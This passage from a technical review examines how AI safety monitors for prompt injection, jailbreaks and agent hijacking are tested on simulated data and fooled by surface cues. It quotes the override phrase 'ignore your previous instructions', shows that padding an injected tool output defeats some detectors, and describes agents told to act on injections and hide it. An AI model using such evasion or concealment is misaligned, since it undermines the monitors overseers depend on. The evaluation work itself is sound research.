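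To prove this, suppose a monitor flags exactly the inputs whose ratio p1(x)/p0(x) exceeds some number k. Flagging an input x adds p1(x) to the TPR and p0(x) to the FPR, so it adds p1(x) − k · p0(x) to TPR − k · FPR. The monitor flags every input for which this contribution is positive and none for which it is negative, so no other monitor can reach a higher total. Another monitor with the same FPR therefore can't have a higher TPR.

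A detector can approximate the ratio's ranking of inputs even if the developer never calculates the ratio. A classifier trained on enough simulated examples learns the probability that an input is an attack, which ranks inputs in the same order as the ratio. Tuning by hand has a similar effect, because keeping each change that raises the simulated AUROC moves the detector's ranking towards the ratio's. This can even happen without any fitting, if the developer writes the same belief about what attacks look like into both the detector and the simulator.

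Beating the baselines on data from the simulation used to design the detector confirms that the code works and that the score approximates the ratio well. The developer could have predicted this result before running the test, so it isn't new evidence about real attacks.

### An example with two features

Suppose a monitor measures two features of each prompt. Among benign prompts they are independent, and each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer believes that attacks raise feature 1, so the simulated attacks have a mean of 3 on feature 1 and the same distribution as benign prompts on feature 2. The ratio is then

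p1/p0 = exp(3x₁ − 4.5)

where x₁ is the value of feature 1. Feature 2 cancels out, so the best detector for this data reads feature 1 alone. By the formula for Gaussian scores, its AUROC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.983. The developer compares it with a baseline that adds the two features together. The sum also shifts by 3, but its standard deviation is √2, so its AUROC is only Φ(3/2), or 0.933.

Now suppose that real attacks raise feature 2 by 3 and leave feature 1 unchanged:

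| | Simulated attacks | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, designed detector | 0.983 | 0.500 |
| AUROC, baseline | 0.933 | 0.933 |
| TPR at 1% FPR, designed detector | 75% | 1% |
| TPR at 1% FPR, baseline | 42% | 42% |

The designed detector is now no better than chance. The baseline does as well as before because it gives both features the same weight.

Real attacks might also be a mixture, with some raising feature 1 and others raising feature 2. The designed detector's AUROC falls below the baseline's once more than about 10% of attacks raise feature 2. At an FPR of 1%, its TPR stays above the baseline's until that share reaches about 45%. The developer can't find the share by simulation, because it depends on what real attackers do.

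The developer also chose the size of the shift, and a formula turns that number into the two AUROCs a paper would report. A shift of 2 would have given AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.841, and a shift of 4 would have given 0.998 and 0.977.

### More samples and more seeds

With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts, the 95% interval around the designed detector's AUROC is about 0.983 ± 0.004. With 100,000 of each, it narrows to about ± 0.0004. Both intervals are correct for the simulator, but the detector's AUROC on the real attacks is 0.5. The intervals cover only the error from drawing a limited number of samples. The error from the developer's wrong belief about attacks is over a hundred times larger here, and simulating more samples does not reduce it.

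Repeating the experiment with fifty random seeds gives fifty samples from the same p0 and p1, so averaging the results only gives a more precise estimate of 0.983. A held-out test set can reveal whether the detector has memorised its training examples, but the held-out examples still come from p0 and p1. A significance test would show that the designed detector beats the baseline, but only on the simulator's data.

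A test on sixty real attacks is better evidence of whether a monitor works on real attacks than a simulated test with fifty seeds and narrow intervals. The precision of the simulated results can mislead readers into thinking they are the stronger evidence.

### What each kind of simulation assumes

Simulations differ in how much the evaluator decides and how much comes from somewhere else:

| Test data | What the evaluator chooses | What comes from elsewhere |
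|---|---|---|
| Random scores or activations | Both distributions, and so the AUROC | Nothing |
| Scripted templates | The wording and the kinds of attack | How the monitor responds to actual text |
| Text from a language model | The model, its instructions and the labelling rule | The wording |
| Recorded runs in a test environment | The tasks, the tools and the attacks | What the agent did |

Random scores or activations are an extreme case of the two-feature example. They can show that a formula is right or that a program runs, but a probe that separates two clusters of random vectors has not been tested on a language model's activations.

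With templates, the monitor at least reads text, and the developer can't predict how a neural network will score it. But twenty templates contain only twenty ideas of what an attack looks like, however many names and topics fill them. Some studies also replace the model under attack with a scripted stand-in. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, compared such a stand-in with a real model and found that the two sets of results had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.47, depending on the task. They therefore treat studies that rely on stand-ins as a source of hypotheses.

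Text from a language model is more varied, and the evaluator no longer controls each word. But the instructions still determine what the attacks and benign inputs are about, and all the text reflects one model's habits, which the monitor may share. When Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B, they noted that a version of the same model had written the AgentDrift sessions the monitor was judging. They therefore base their main claims about this monitor on AgentDojo, whose recorded runs come from other models.

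In recorded runs, a real agent decides what to do, so a hijacked session shows how that agent behaves when an attack works. The evaluator still picks the tasks and writes the attacks, and most of the hijacked sessions can come from one agent. In the AgentDojo runs that Abbasi's group used, one version of GPT-4o supplied 81% of them.

Some benchmarks combine two of these kinds. For the prompt-injection part of their benchmark, Pramod and colleagues took recorded AgentDojo runs up to the message containing the injected instruction, then had Gemma 4 write the rest. For the harmful versions, they told Gemma to carry out the injected task and never mention it afterwards. Because Gemma was following the researchers' request rather than being misled by the injection, a monitor that detects these runs may or may not detect an agent that has really been hijacked.

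### Recent monitors and their simulations

One section of *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests its monitors on telemetry, the measurements that a monitor receives at each step of an agent's run. A simulator generates these measurements, including the uncertainty of the agent's tokens, the delay and the error flags, without running a language model. The test therefore measures only whether the monitors can recover a pattern that the researchers put there. The paper is unusually open about this. It says that the signature of each kind of failure is "designed in" and that "no deployment claim rests on it".

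The same paper also shows how much one assumed number can matter. Its monitor is a cascade that passes doubtful steps to a language model acting as judge. In the simulation, the cascade achieved 83% of the detection the judge would by reading every step, with 8% of the calls. But the researchers had assumed the judge's error rates. When they measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 prompts from collected runs, it caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5%. Both assumed values lay outside the measured intervals. The paper therefore lowers its detection figure from 82%, the result over five seeds, to 43%, but keeps its claim about saving calls.

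Pramod's group tested their monitors only on synthetic sessions. Their main claim is that a monitor should judge an agent's actions, not the content of the messages the agent receives. Such a monitor had an AUROC of 0.95 on decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests, and 0.99 on prompt injection. Because Gemma both wrote the sessions and ran the main monitors, the researchers repeated the core tests with eight other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a good check on whether Gemma recognises its own writing, but the tests still use Gemma's behaviour in place of real agents' behaviour.

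The researchers list the use of a single model as a limitation and say that good results on the benchmark don't show whether the monitors are robust to a deliberate adversary. They also warn against treating the AUROCs as evidence that the monitors are ready to screen real traffic. Their claim about actions and content is therefore limited to a comparison between monitor designs on one set of sessions, and the evidence supports that narrower claim.

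Other papers test less and explain their results with more confidence. *TraceAegis* (2025) introduces a detector that checks an agent's records against rules about the order of its actions and constraints on its behaviour. On TraceAegis-Bench, which the same researchers built, the detector beats general-purpose language models in F1 and accuracy, and the paper attributes this to how the detector frames the problem. That explanation may be right, but the benchmark's anomalies are violations of structure and meaning, which are much the same two things the detector checks. The test therefore can't show whether the detector did better because of its framing or because the benchmark closely matches what it checks.

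Abbasi and colleagues found no test of *TraceAegis* on shifted data or on a second benchmark. Six of the eleven evaluations they audited had no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other five had only a partial one.

### The DARPA evaluations of 1998 and 1999

Computer security researchers faced the same problem in the late 1990s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, paid MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to compare intrusion detectors in 1998 and 1999. Real network traffic contains private data, so the laboratory simulated the traffic of an Air Force base and ran scripted attacks against a few machines on the network. In 1999, eight organisations received three weeks of this traffic to develop 18 detectors, which the laboratory then tested on two more weeks from the same simulation. The best four detectors caught 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed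 to detect, with at most ten false alarms a day.

The evaluation was circular because the development data and the test data came from the same simulator, even though the organisations hadn't built it.

In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh reviewed the published record of the evaluations and found no validation of the background traffic. False alarms come entirely from that traffic, so in his view the laboratory had to show that detectors would raise similar numbers of them on real and simulated data. He gave two reasons to doubt that they would. On the four days he checked, the simulated base produced between 9 and 51 kilobits per second, while one university building with about 100 workstations averaged around 500. Real traffic also contains a lot of harmless garbage, such as malformed packets from badly written software, and the published descriptions didn't mention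 any in the simulated traffic.

McHugh made similar points about the attacks. The four categories had roughly similar numbers of attacks, although probes are by far the most common in practice. Most attacks targeted a handful of machines, so a team could have cut its false alarms by ignoring the other machines on the base, though he didn't accuse anyone of doing so. He also objected to the baseline, a simple string matcher meant to represent commercial products, because the commercial systems the laboratory cited were much more sophisticated.

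McHugh's most general criticism resembles the argument about p0 and p1. A detector tuned to the mix of attacks and background in the training data will do well on test data with the same mix. To expect the same performance on a real network, someone has to either show that the simulated mix is accurate or find accurate training data for each network. McHugh thought the evaluators hadn't done the first and that the second might be impossible.

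McHugh's answer to whether the artificial traffic had distorted the results was "Perhaps and perhaps not". He had no experiment of his own, and he allowed that unpublished details might resolve some of his complaints. He argued only that whoever runs the simulation bears the burden of proof.

### A detector that reads one byte

Three years later, Mahoney and Chan (2003) ran the missing experiment in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data*. They built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work". It looks at a single byte of the packet that opens a connection, records which values of that byte occur during training, and afterwards raises an alarm at any new value.

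They chose promising bytes on the development weeks, as a participant would have done, and then ran the detector on the test weeks. The best version read the third byte of the sender's network address. It caught 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms in total, which would have made it competitive with the top systems of 1999.

Mahoney and Chan then added an equal number of hours of traffic from a real university server to both the training and the test data. The same detector now caught no attacks. It also raised no false alarms, presumably because every possible value of the byte had appeared in the training data.

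Comparing the two kinds of traffic explains the collapse. Only 29 outside addresses opened connections in the simulated training weeks, so an attack from any other address stood out. New addresses are normal on a public web server, and the real one had 24,924 outside addresses, 45% of which appeared in only one session.

Another byte holds a counter that falls by one each time a packet passes through a router. Hostile packets in the simulation often had a value one lower than background packets did, probably because the laboratory generated the two on different physical machines. The simulated training traffic contained 9 values of this counter and the real traffic 177, so an unfamiliar value is very weak evidence of an attack on a real network.

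Mahoney and Chan also ran the same test on four serious detectors they had developed on this data. The table shows how many of the 177 attacks each detector caught with 100 false alarms, and how many of those detections Mahoney and Chan considered plausible, meaning that the feature behind the alarm had some real connection to the attack.

| Detector | Simulated traffic | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|
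| NETAD | 128, 61 plausible | 41, 27 plausible |
| LERAD | 87, 49 plausible | 30, 25 plausible |
| PHAD | 51, 31 plausible | 23, 19 plausible |
| ALAD | 47, 16 plausible | 12, 10 plausible |

The simulated traffic made these detectors look two to four times as effective. Many of the detections lost on the mixed traffic were implausible to begin with. In the simulation, LERAD caught 26 attacks by the sender's address, only 8 of them plausibly. It caught none by address on the mixed traffic. Plausible detections also fell, because real traffic contains more odd events, which use up the 100 allowed false alarms sooner and push the threshold higher.

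The four detectors rank in the same order in both columns, but simulated traffic isn't reliable for ranking detectors, just as it isn't for absolute numbers. The one-byte detector caught more attacks than PHAD or ALAD on the simulated traffic, with fewer false alarms, but caught none on the mixed traffic.

The real traffic came from only one server and contained a few real attacks, which could have hidden some of the simulated ones. Mahoney and Chan also call their criteria for a plausible detection somewhat subjective, and they tested the network recordings but not the logs from the attacked machines. These limitations don't make it likely that the one-byte detector would work on a real network.

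Researchers kept using the data after the critiques. KDnuggets (2007) reported that they used it, and a competition dataset derived from it, "for lack of anything better". Six years after the experiment, *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) still described the data as widely used despite its known artefacts.

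For monitors of language models, the closest parallel is in the benign data. The simulated base had too few visitors and no garbage, which kept false alarms artificially low. Similarly, a language model asked to write benign prompts is unlikely to produce the half-finished sentences, pasted error logs and odd mixtures of languages that real users send. Tehabsim's group calibrated detectors on tidy, curated instructions, and those detectors exceeded their false-positive limits on real users' prompts, apparently for a similar reason.

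Mixing in real data is a useful remedy if some of the harmless data is still simulated. Mahoney and Chan kept the simulated background alongside the real traffic, so a detector couldn't find attacks just by telling simulated packets from real ones. An evaluator who combines real users' prompts with attacks written by a language model loses that protection, because the detector may learn to recognise the model's writing style instead of the attacks.

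### What simulation is good for

McHugh accepted that many sound experiments use contrived conditions, usually because the experimenter wants to control something. Simulation has several uses that don't require realistic attacks.

One is that the right answer is known. In real logs, people can disagree for a long time about when an agent first went wrong. The simulator in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* places the start of each failure at a known step, so the researchers can measure exactly how late an alarm comes. When the evaluator knows both distributions, even the best possible score is known. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses the bound

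balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ · TV(p0, p1)

Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and 1 − FPR. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between TPR and FPR that any monitor could achieve on the two distributions. In the two-feature example the TV is 0.87, so no monitor can exceed a balanced accuracy of 93%. The baseline reaches 86% at its best threshold, which is 8 points short when the difference is taken before rounding. Outside a simulation, an evaluator can't tell from a score of 86% whether the monitor is poor or the task is hard.

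Simulation can also supply examples of failures and attacks that are too rare, private or dangerous to collect. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* gives this as its second reason for simulating, since one kind of failure, in which the agent's statements lose touch with its sources, didn't occur in its real data. Anthropic's synthetic prompts about biological weapons are a more serious case, because it would be dangerous to wait for a few hundred real attempts before building a monitor. In such cases, a simulated test is much better than none, provided that its result isn't presented as a detection rate for real attempts.

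A third use of simulation is to change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Pramod and colleagues made 1,644 copies of harmful sessions, each identical to the original until a message where the agent refuses instead of going along. An evaluator could hardly find such matched pairs in real traffic. Any difference in a monitor's response to the two versions must come from the refusal and what follows it. With most of the models tested, the monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies in which the agent refused at the first harmful step, far above the 10% budget.

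Changing the simulator directly tests how much it matters. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies a detector that uses an agent's internal signals to identify failed runs. In its main dataset, GPT-4o plays the customer whom the agent serves. When the researchers regenerated the data with Qwen2.5-32B as the customer, the AUROC for a Llama-3.1-8B agent fell only from 0.842 to 0.834. The new set has only 13 successful runs in 150, so the agreement could be partly luck. With Mistral-Small-24B as the agent, in the airline part of the test, the AUROC was 0.64. The result therefore seems to depend more on the agent or the task than on which model plays the customer.

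The developer in the two-feature example could have done something similar. Instead of fifty seeds, the developer could keep the total size of the shift at 3 and vary how attacks divide it between the two features:

| Shift in feature 1 | Shift in feature 2 | AUROC, designed detector | AUROC, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.983 | 0.933 |
| 2.77 | 1.15 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 2.12 | 2.12 | 0.933 | 0.983 |
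| 0.00 | 3.00 | 0.500 | 0.933 |

Four rows are enough to show that the designed detector does best only if attacks act almost entirely through feature 1. The table doesn't show which row is closest to real attacks, so the developer would have to measure how much real attacks act through that feature.

Lastly, a simulation can show that a design doesn't work. A detector that follows the simulator's own assumptions should do well on simulated data, so success there is only weak evidence for the design. If the detector fails, something is wrong with the idea, the code or the amount of training data, and it takes little effort to find this out before collecting real data.

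A monitor's failure also depends on the evaluator's choices. In the benchmark by Pramod's group, a monitor that read the whole conversation and judged its intent had an AUROC of 0.96 on decomposition attacks but 0.52 on prompt injection. The researchers conclude that such monitors specialise too much in one threat. But the benign sessions in the injection test contain the same planted instructions as the harmful ones, except that the agent ignores them. A monitor that reacts to the instructions will flag both kinds of session, and half of its correct detections will count as false alarms. That is a real failure for an operator who wants to stop harmful actions, but one who wants to hear about every planted instruction would need to relabel the sessions before rejecting the monitor.

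## Surface cues in generated and assembled test data

A surface cue is a feature, such as a phrase, a template or a length, that separates attacks from benign inputs in one dataset but is not what makes an input harmful. A monitor that relies on one can score very well on that dataset and badly on others. Text from a single simulator is especially likely to contain surface cues, but test sets assembled from real people's writing contain them too.

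### How the label gets into the text

Surface cues in generated data usually arise because each class has its own instructions. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) documents this problem in its own benchmark, the synthetic one from the section on rare attacks. One language model wrote all 12,536 agent sessions. It had separate instructions for each category, with one worked example, and it tended to reuse patterns it had already seen. As a result, 28.9% of the planted instructions name an address at the same invented domain, and 75% of the hard benign sessions mention $5,000.

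Accidents in how the data is produced can have the same effect. Each session is set in a small invented world with a user, an employer and a few contacts. The jobs that generated the different categories started at the same time, and in four of the five subject areas most of the worlds ended up in only one category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a lookup that ignores everything the agent does and returns the most common category for that world in the training data. It correctly classified 86.1% of sessions as hijacked or not, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not hijacked".

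In an assembled test set, surface cues come from differences between the source collections. If the attacks come from a list of harmful requests and the benign prompts from a set of instructions for training chatbots, the two classes also differ in author, length and grammar. A classifier can then label a prompt correctly just by recognising which collection it came from.

Repetition is a third cause of surface cues. AgentDojo, the benchmark of recorded agent runs, builds its injections from a few fixed templates, so the same strings appear in thousands of runs. These strings are somewhat relevant, because real attackers also write things like "ignore your previous instructions". But an attacker can easily evade a monitor that depends on a phrase by not using that phrase.

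### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the standard test but fails under other conditions. In one of its examples, a network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

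Their toy example shows why a held-out test doesn't reveal this. A network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network could use the shape, the location or, since the moons are smaller, the number of white pixels. All three rules also work on held-out pictures from the same source, so the test score can't show which one the network learned. It had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where location no longer predicted the shape.

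### Probes, word counts and cleaned prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim that safety monitors learn shortcuts, in *False Sense of Security*. They trained each activation probe on one benign and one malicious dataset, using the last layer of a Gemma, Llama or Qwen model, and tested it on a held-out fifth of the same data. Accuracy was always above 98%. Naive Bayes classifiers trained on the same data, which only count words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%.

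Next, they asked GPT-4o to "clean" the harmful prompts by replacing the dangerous words with innocent ones and keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A monitor that recognises harm should let these prompts through, but the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of them. Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, so that they kept their innocent meaning but lost the original phrasing. The results for probes whose benign training data came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, were:

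| Model | Malicious dataset | Accuracy, original data | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and paraphrased prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

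The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless but alarming-sounding XSTest questions. Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn the phrasing of instructions and trigger words rather than what makes a request harmful. Other types of classifier, and probes on other layers, gave similar results.

### How much the experiments support

The comparison with naive Bayes is the weakest part of the argument. It shows that word counts are enough to separate these datasets, so 98% accuracy on them is no evidence that a probe detects harm. But the comparison isn't evidence that the probe uses word counts either. If every harmful prompt in a dataset is oddly phrased and no harmless prompt is, a detector of harm and a detector of odd phrasing will both score 100%. Geirhos and colleagues likewise caution that a surprisingly strong baseline doesn't imply that a network lacks the higher ability.

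The cleaned prompts are much better evidence because they separate phrasing from harm, but some are close to nonsense. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the originals, with "launder money" → "lauder clothes" as an example. A language model might read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder". Paraphrasing would remove such oddities along with the phrasing, so either change could explain the recovery in the last column.

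The study also lacks a control in which the harmful prompts are paraphrased in the same way. If the probes had let those through too, that would show that they respond mainly to phrasing. If the probes had still flagged them, that would show that they respond to harm as well but give phrasing too much weight.

A further experiment tested the probes on new datasets. Each probe was trained on Alpaca and one of two malicious sets, then classified prompts from Dolly, which are all benign, and from HarmBench and AdvBench, which are all malicious. The probes correctly classified 79% to 95% of the Dolly prompts, but flagged at most 31% of HarmBench and 43% of AdvBench. In nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a smaller share of HarmBench than of Dolly, so at that threshold it did worse than random flagging.

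This is a failure for anyone who planned to use those probes with that threshold. But Wang and colleagues scored each dataset separately at a fixed threshold, so their results don't show whether the probes could still rank harmful prompts above benign ones. For example, the Llama-3.1-70B probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions as its malicious set flagged 5.4% of the benign prompts in Dolly and 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Those two rates give one point on a ROC curve, and the area under a curve through that point can be anywhere from 0.005 (0.946 × 0.005) to 0.95 (1 − 0.054 × 0.995). A new threshold would recover most of the detection if the AUROC is near the top of that range, but if it is near the bottom, the probe almost always scores benign prompts above harmful ones.

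The second possibility is plausible. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists largely of instructions, so a probe could separate the two by grammatical form. The requests in AdvBench are also instructions, so such a probe would classify them as benign. The study didn't test this explanation. A first step would have been to score the Dolly and HarmBench prompts together and report the AUROC.

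Wang and colleagues add that the models themselves recognise harm, because the models classified at least 96.5% of each dataset correctly when asked directly. A model that has not trained on these datasets can't have learned their quirks as a probe can. But they report this test only on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench in their original wording, where alarming words alone would be enough to classify many prompts correctly. Asking the models about the cleaned prompts would have made a fairer comparison with the probes.

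David and Fomin respond to part of this criticism by noting that their "A" or "B" suffix (see the section on baselines) improved a probe's ranking even though it contained no attack vocabulary. They do not claim that the probe detects true harmfulness.

### Two agent benchmarks that word counts can solve

Abbasi and colleagues found equally strong cues in both benchmarks they used. Their text classifier that reached an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift was a logistic regression on word frequencies. The token "2026" had the largest weight towards a benign verdict. In the training data, it occurs in 74% of ordinary sessions and 85% of sessions where the agent resisted an injection, but in only 5% of hijacked sessions. The date has nothing to do with hijacking, and its frequency differs only because each category had its own template.

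On AgentDojo, an untrained rule did as well by flagging any run that contains at least one of five fixed attack strings. The strings appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the benign ones, which gives an AUROC of (1 + 0.996)/2, or 0.998. They also appear in 94.7% of the runs where the injection failed. The rule therefore detects planted instructions whether or not the agent obeyed them, which would not show up in a test set without failed attacks.

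The detector that Abbasi and colleagues call behavioural never reads the text, but it also relied on a surface cue. It uses ten features, such as the number of steps and the share of tools that write or send something. Its largest weight was on the average length of the tool outputs, which are shorter in hijacked AgentDrift sessions. Even steps unrelated to the attack were short in those sessions, which suggests that the generator produced less text for that category. When the researchers tested on subject areas left out of training, removing the two length features lowered the AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22. The two features alone came within about 0.05 of the full detector.

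The length cue is weak and reversed in AgentDojo, where hijacked runs have slightly longer outputs. Such benchmark-specific cues help explain why detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo.

### Checking with a content-only baseline

An evaluator can start looking for such cues by training two simple classifiers on the detector's own training data, one using only words and short phrases and the other using only numbers such as length, position and step count. If either classifier's AUROC on the detector's test set is close to the detector's, the test set can't show that the detector uses more than surface cues.

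In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) checked for surface cues in the data used to test probes that monitor an agent for injections in AgentDojo. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read an injection with other moments from the same attacked runs, so the two classes also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text has just arrived. A logistic regression on seven measures of these differences, without any words or activations, had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the probes.

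Vocabulary is also a strong cue in many prompt datasets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word frequencies alone gave AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaks. For sentiment, where negation can reverse a word's meaning (as in "not bad"), word frequencies gave 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method based on a model's internal representations.

A low score from a weak baseline is little evidence that a benchmark lacks surface cues. Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested AgentDrift with a classifier that used six features, including external recipients, external links and a list of 26 suspicious terms. It had an AUROC of 0.734 and caught 55% of the attacks, and they concluded that keyword shortcuts could not solve the benchmark. But their test covered only the cues that those six features measured, and the word-frequency classifier later reached an AUROC of 0.999.

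A detector that beats its baseline may still be relying on surface cues. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for flattering agreement with word frequencies in the replies. On a Llama model, the probes were ahead by 0.03 to 0.08 in AUROC. This gap shows only that the probes pick up something that word frequencies miss, which could be meaning or a subtler feature of style. It doesn't support the paper's inference that the activations contain information beyond what is in the text, because a model computes its activations from the text it has read.

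### Removing or swapping the cue

The second check changes only the suspected cue. The evaluator masks the phrase, names or dates in the test data and scores the detector again. A large drop in AUROC shows that the detector depended on the cue, provided the edit didn't make the text strange in some other way. A matched control edit, such as inserting neutral words, as *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* does, helps rule that out.

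If the AUROC doesn't drop, that proves much less. When Abbasi and colleagues masked the details of each world, anonymised names or removed all digits from AgentDrift, including "2026", the word-frequency classifier's AUROC changed by at most 0.001. It had many other template words to rely on. Suppose that fifty words each appear in 30% of attacks and 10% of benign inputs, independently of one another. A single word gives an AUROC of only 0.60, but a count of all fifty gives

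Φ(0.2 · √50 / √(0.21 + 0.09)) = Φ(2.58) = 0.995

where 0.2 is the difference between the two rates and 0.21 and 0.09 are the variances for one word in each class. Removing ten of the words still leaves 0.99. An evaluator who suspects this kind of redundancy should keep removing cues until the content-only baseline falls to chance, and then see what remains of the detector's performance.

Swapping is a stronger test than masking because it gives an attack the cue that belongs to the benign class. Geirhos and colleagues did the equivalent with images, showing that standard networks classify a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. For AgentDrift, Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to the tool output that carried the injection, which made hijacked sessions look long and therefore benign. With thresholds unchanged, the TPR of the regression on behaviour and tools fell from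 77.1% to 3.3%, and the recurrent network's fell from 68.2% to zero. The TPR of a third detector, which reads the text of each step through an embedding model, fell from 79.6% to 53.1%. An attacker writes that tool output and could pad it too, although the researchers didn't test whether padded injections still work.

Neither kind of edit reveals a cue that nobody has thought of. Known cues may also be only part of the problem. According to David and Fomin, *When Benchmarks Lie* found that these cues don't explain the drop on unfamiliar datasets.

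### Matched pairs

To control for surface cues without guessing each one, an evaluator can pair each attack with a benign input that differs only in being harmless. The detector can't use anything the two share, such as topic, position or template, to tell them apart. The evaluator then reports the AUROC of attacks against their paired benign inputs and the share of those benign inputs that the detector flags at its usual threshold.

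Kale and Vishwanath built several such comparisons. The clean twin is the same moment of the same task without the injection. The look-alike keeps the injection's formatted block but fills it with a harmless notice. A third version replaces the injection with a harmless instruction for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. They also added clean runs, twins and look-alikes to the training data as extra negatives, along with attacks stripped of their formatting as extra positives. The table gives medians over six models, in applications that the probes had trained on, with a threshold of 0.5:

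| | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, attack against clean twin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90% | 81% | 33% |
| Attacks without formatting flagged | 98% | 97% | 96% |

The first column shows why both results are needed. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.99 in the usual test but 0.87 against clean twins, so some of its apparent performance came from the position and length of the text. But 0.87 is still far better than chance, and a probe that flags 80% of the twins also has a badly placed threshold. The probes that flagged the cleaned prompts in *False Sense of Security* might likewise have scored the harmful originals higher, but the published accuracies can't show whether they did.

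A matched pair controls only for the features that its two members share. Adding only the twins to the training data cut the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, but the monitor still flagged 89% of the look-alikes. When only the look-alikes were added, it flagged 12% of the look-alikes and 37% of the twins.

Even the full set leaves a cue in place, because AgentDojo uses one attacker account per application. The same bank account number or email address appears repeatedly in attacks and never in a clean twin. The matched data raised the median AUROC against twins from 0.92 to 0.98 in familiar applications, but only from 0.91 to 0.92 in applications that the probes hadn't seen, which have different accounts. Some of the improvement in familiar applications may therefore come from strings like these. False alerts still fell in new applications, from 39% of clean twins to 6%.

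### Benign text from the attack generator

If a language model wrote the attacks, the same model should also write some of the benign inputs, so that its style no longer reveals the class. The evaluator uses the same instructions, worked examples and post-processing for both classes, and changes only the goal of the request. A detector that flags many of these benign inputs, but few benign inputs from other sources, has probably learned the language model's style or template.

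Generating every class with the same model does not remove surface cues. In AgentDrift, the separate instructions for each category produced separate vocabularies, although Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that style can't separate the classes because one generator wrote them all. The program that builds the data should draw names, dates, lengths and the position of the suspicious passage from a common pool before it assigns the class. For their next release, Pinjari and Saint-Germain plan a single pool of worlds for each subject area, varied attack addresses and random injection positions.

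Benign labels also need checking, and a language model used for this can be misled by the same surface cue that the test examines. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that had generated AgentDrift to review the data, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard benign sessions, typically because they contained suspicious content. A manual audit of 1,200 sessions from all categories found 99.6% correctly labelled and attributed the rejections to errors by the reviewing model. Filtering the data by the model's verdicts would have removed almost every example that could reveal when a detector is only responding to suspicious wording.

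Using the same generator for harmful and benign inputs removes its style as a cue, but it also makes the benign inputs less like what people write. The false positive rate (FPR) on these benign inputs can reveal that a monitor relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't estimate the FPR on real users' prompts.

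## Testing on data from another source

A monitor that depends on a surface cue fails where the cue is missing. Testing it on data from a different source can therefore expose this dependence even if nobody has identified the cue. The test can still miss cues that its data share with the training data.

### From random splits to real traffic

Leakage is information in the training data that helps a monitor on the test set but wouldn't help it with new attacks. Each kind of test below removes some of it:

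| Test data | Leakage removed | What training and test data can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts from the same data | Exact copies, if the evaluator removes duplicates | Tasks, attack methods, templates and sources |
| Unseen tasks or requests | Rewordings of requests in the training data | Attack methods, templates and sources |
| An unseen attack family | The wording and structure of that method | The benign data, and often the source of the attacks |
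| An unseen dataset | Its authors' choices of topic, format and length | Methods and generators common to several datasets |
| Text from a different generator | The habits of the program or model behind the training data | The evaluator's ideas about attacks and ordinary use |
| Real traffic | The evaluator's choice of prompts | The same users, if the training data came from the same service |

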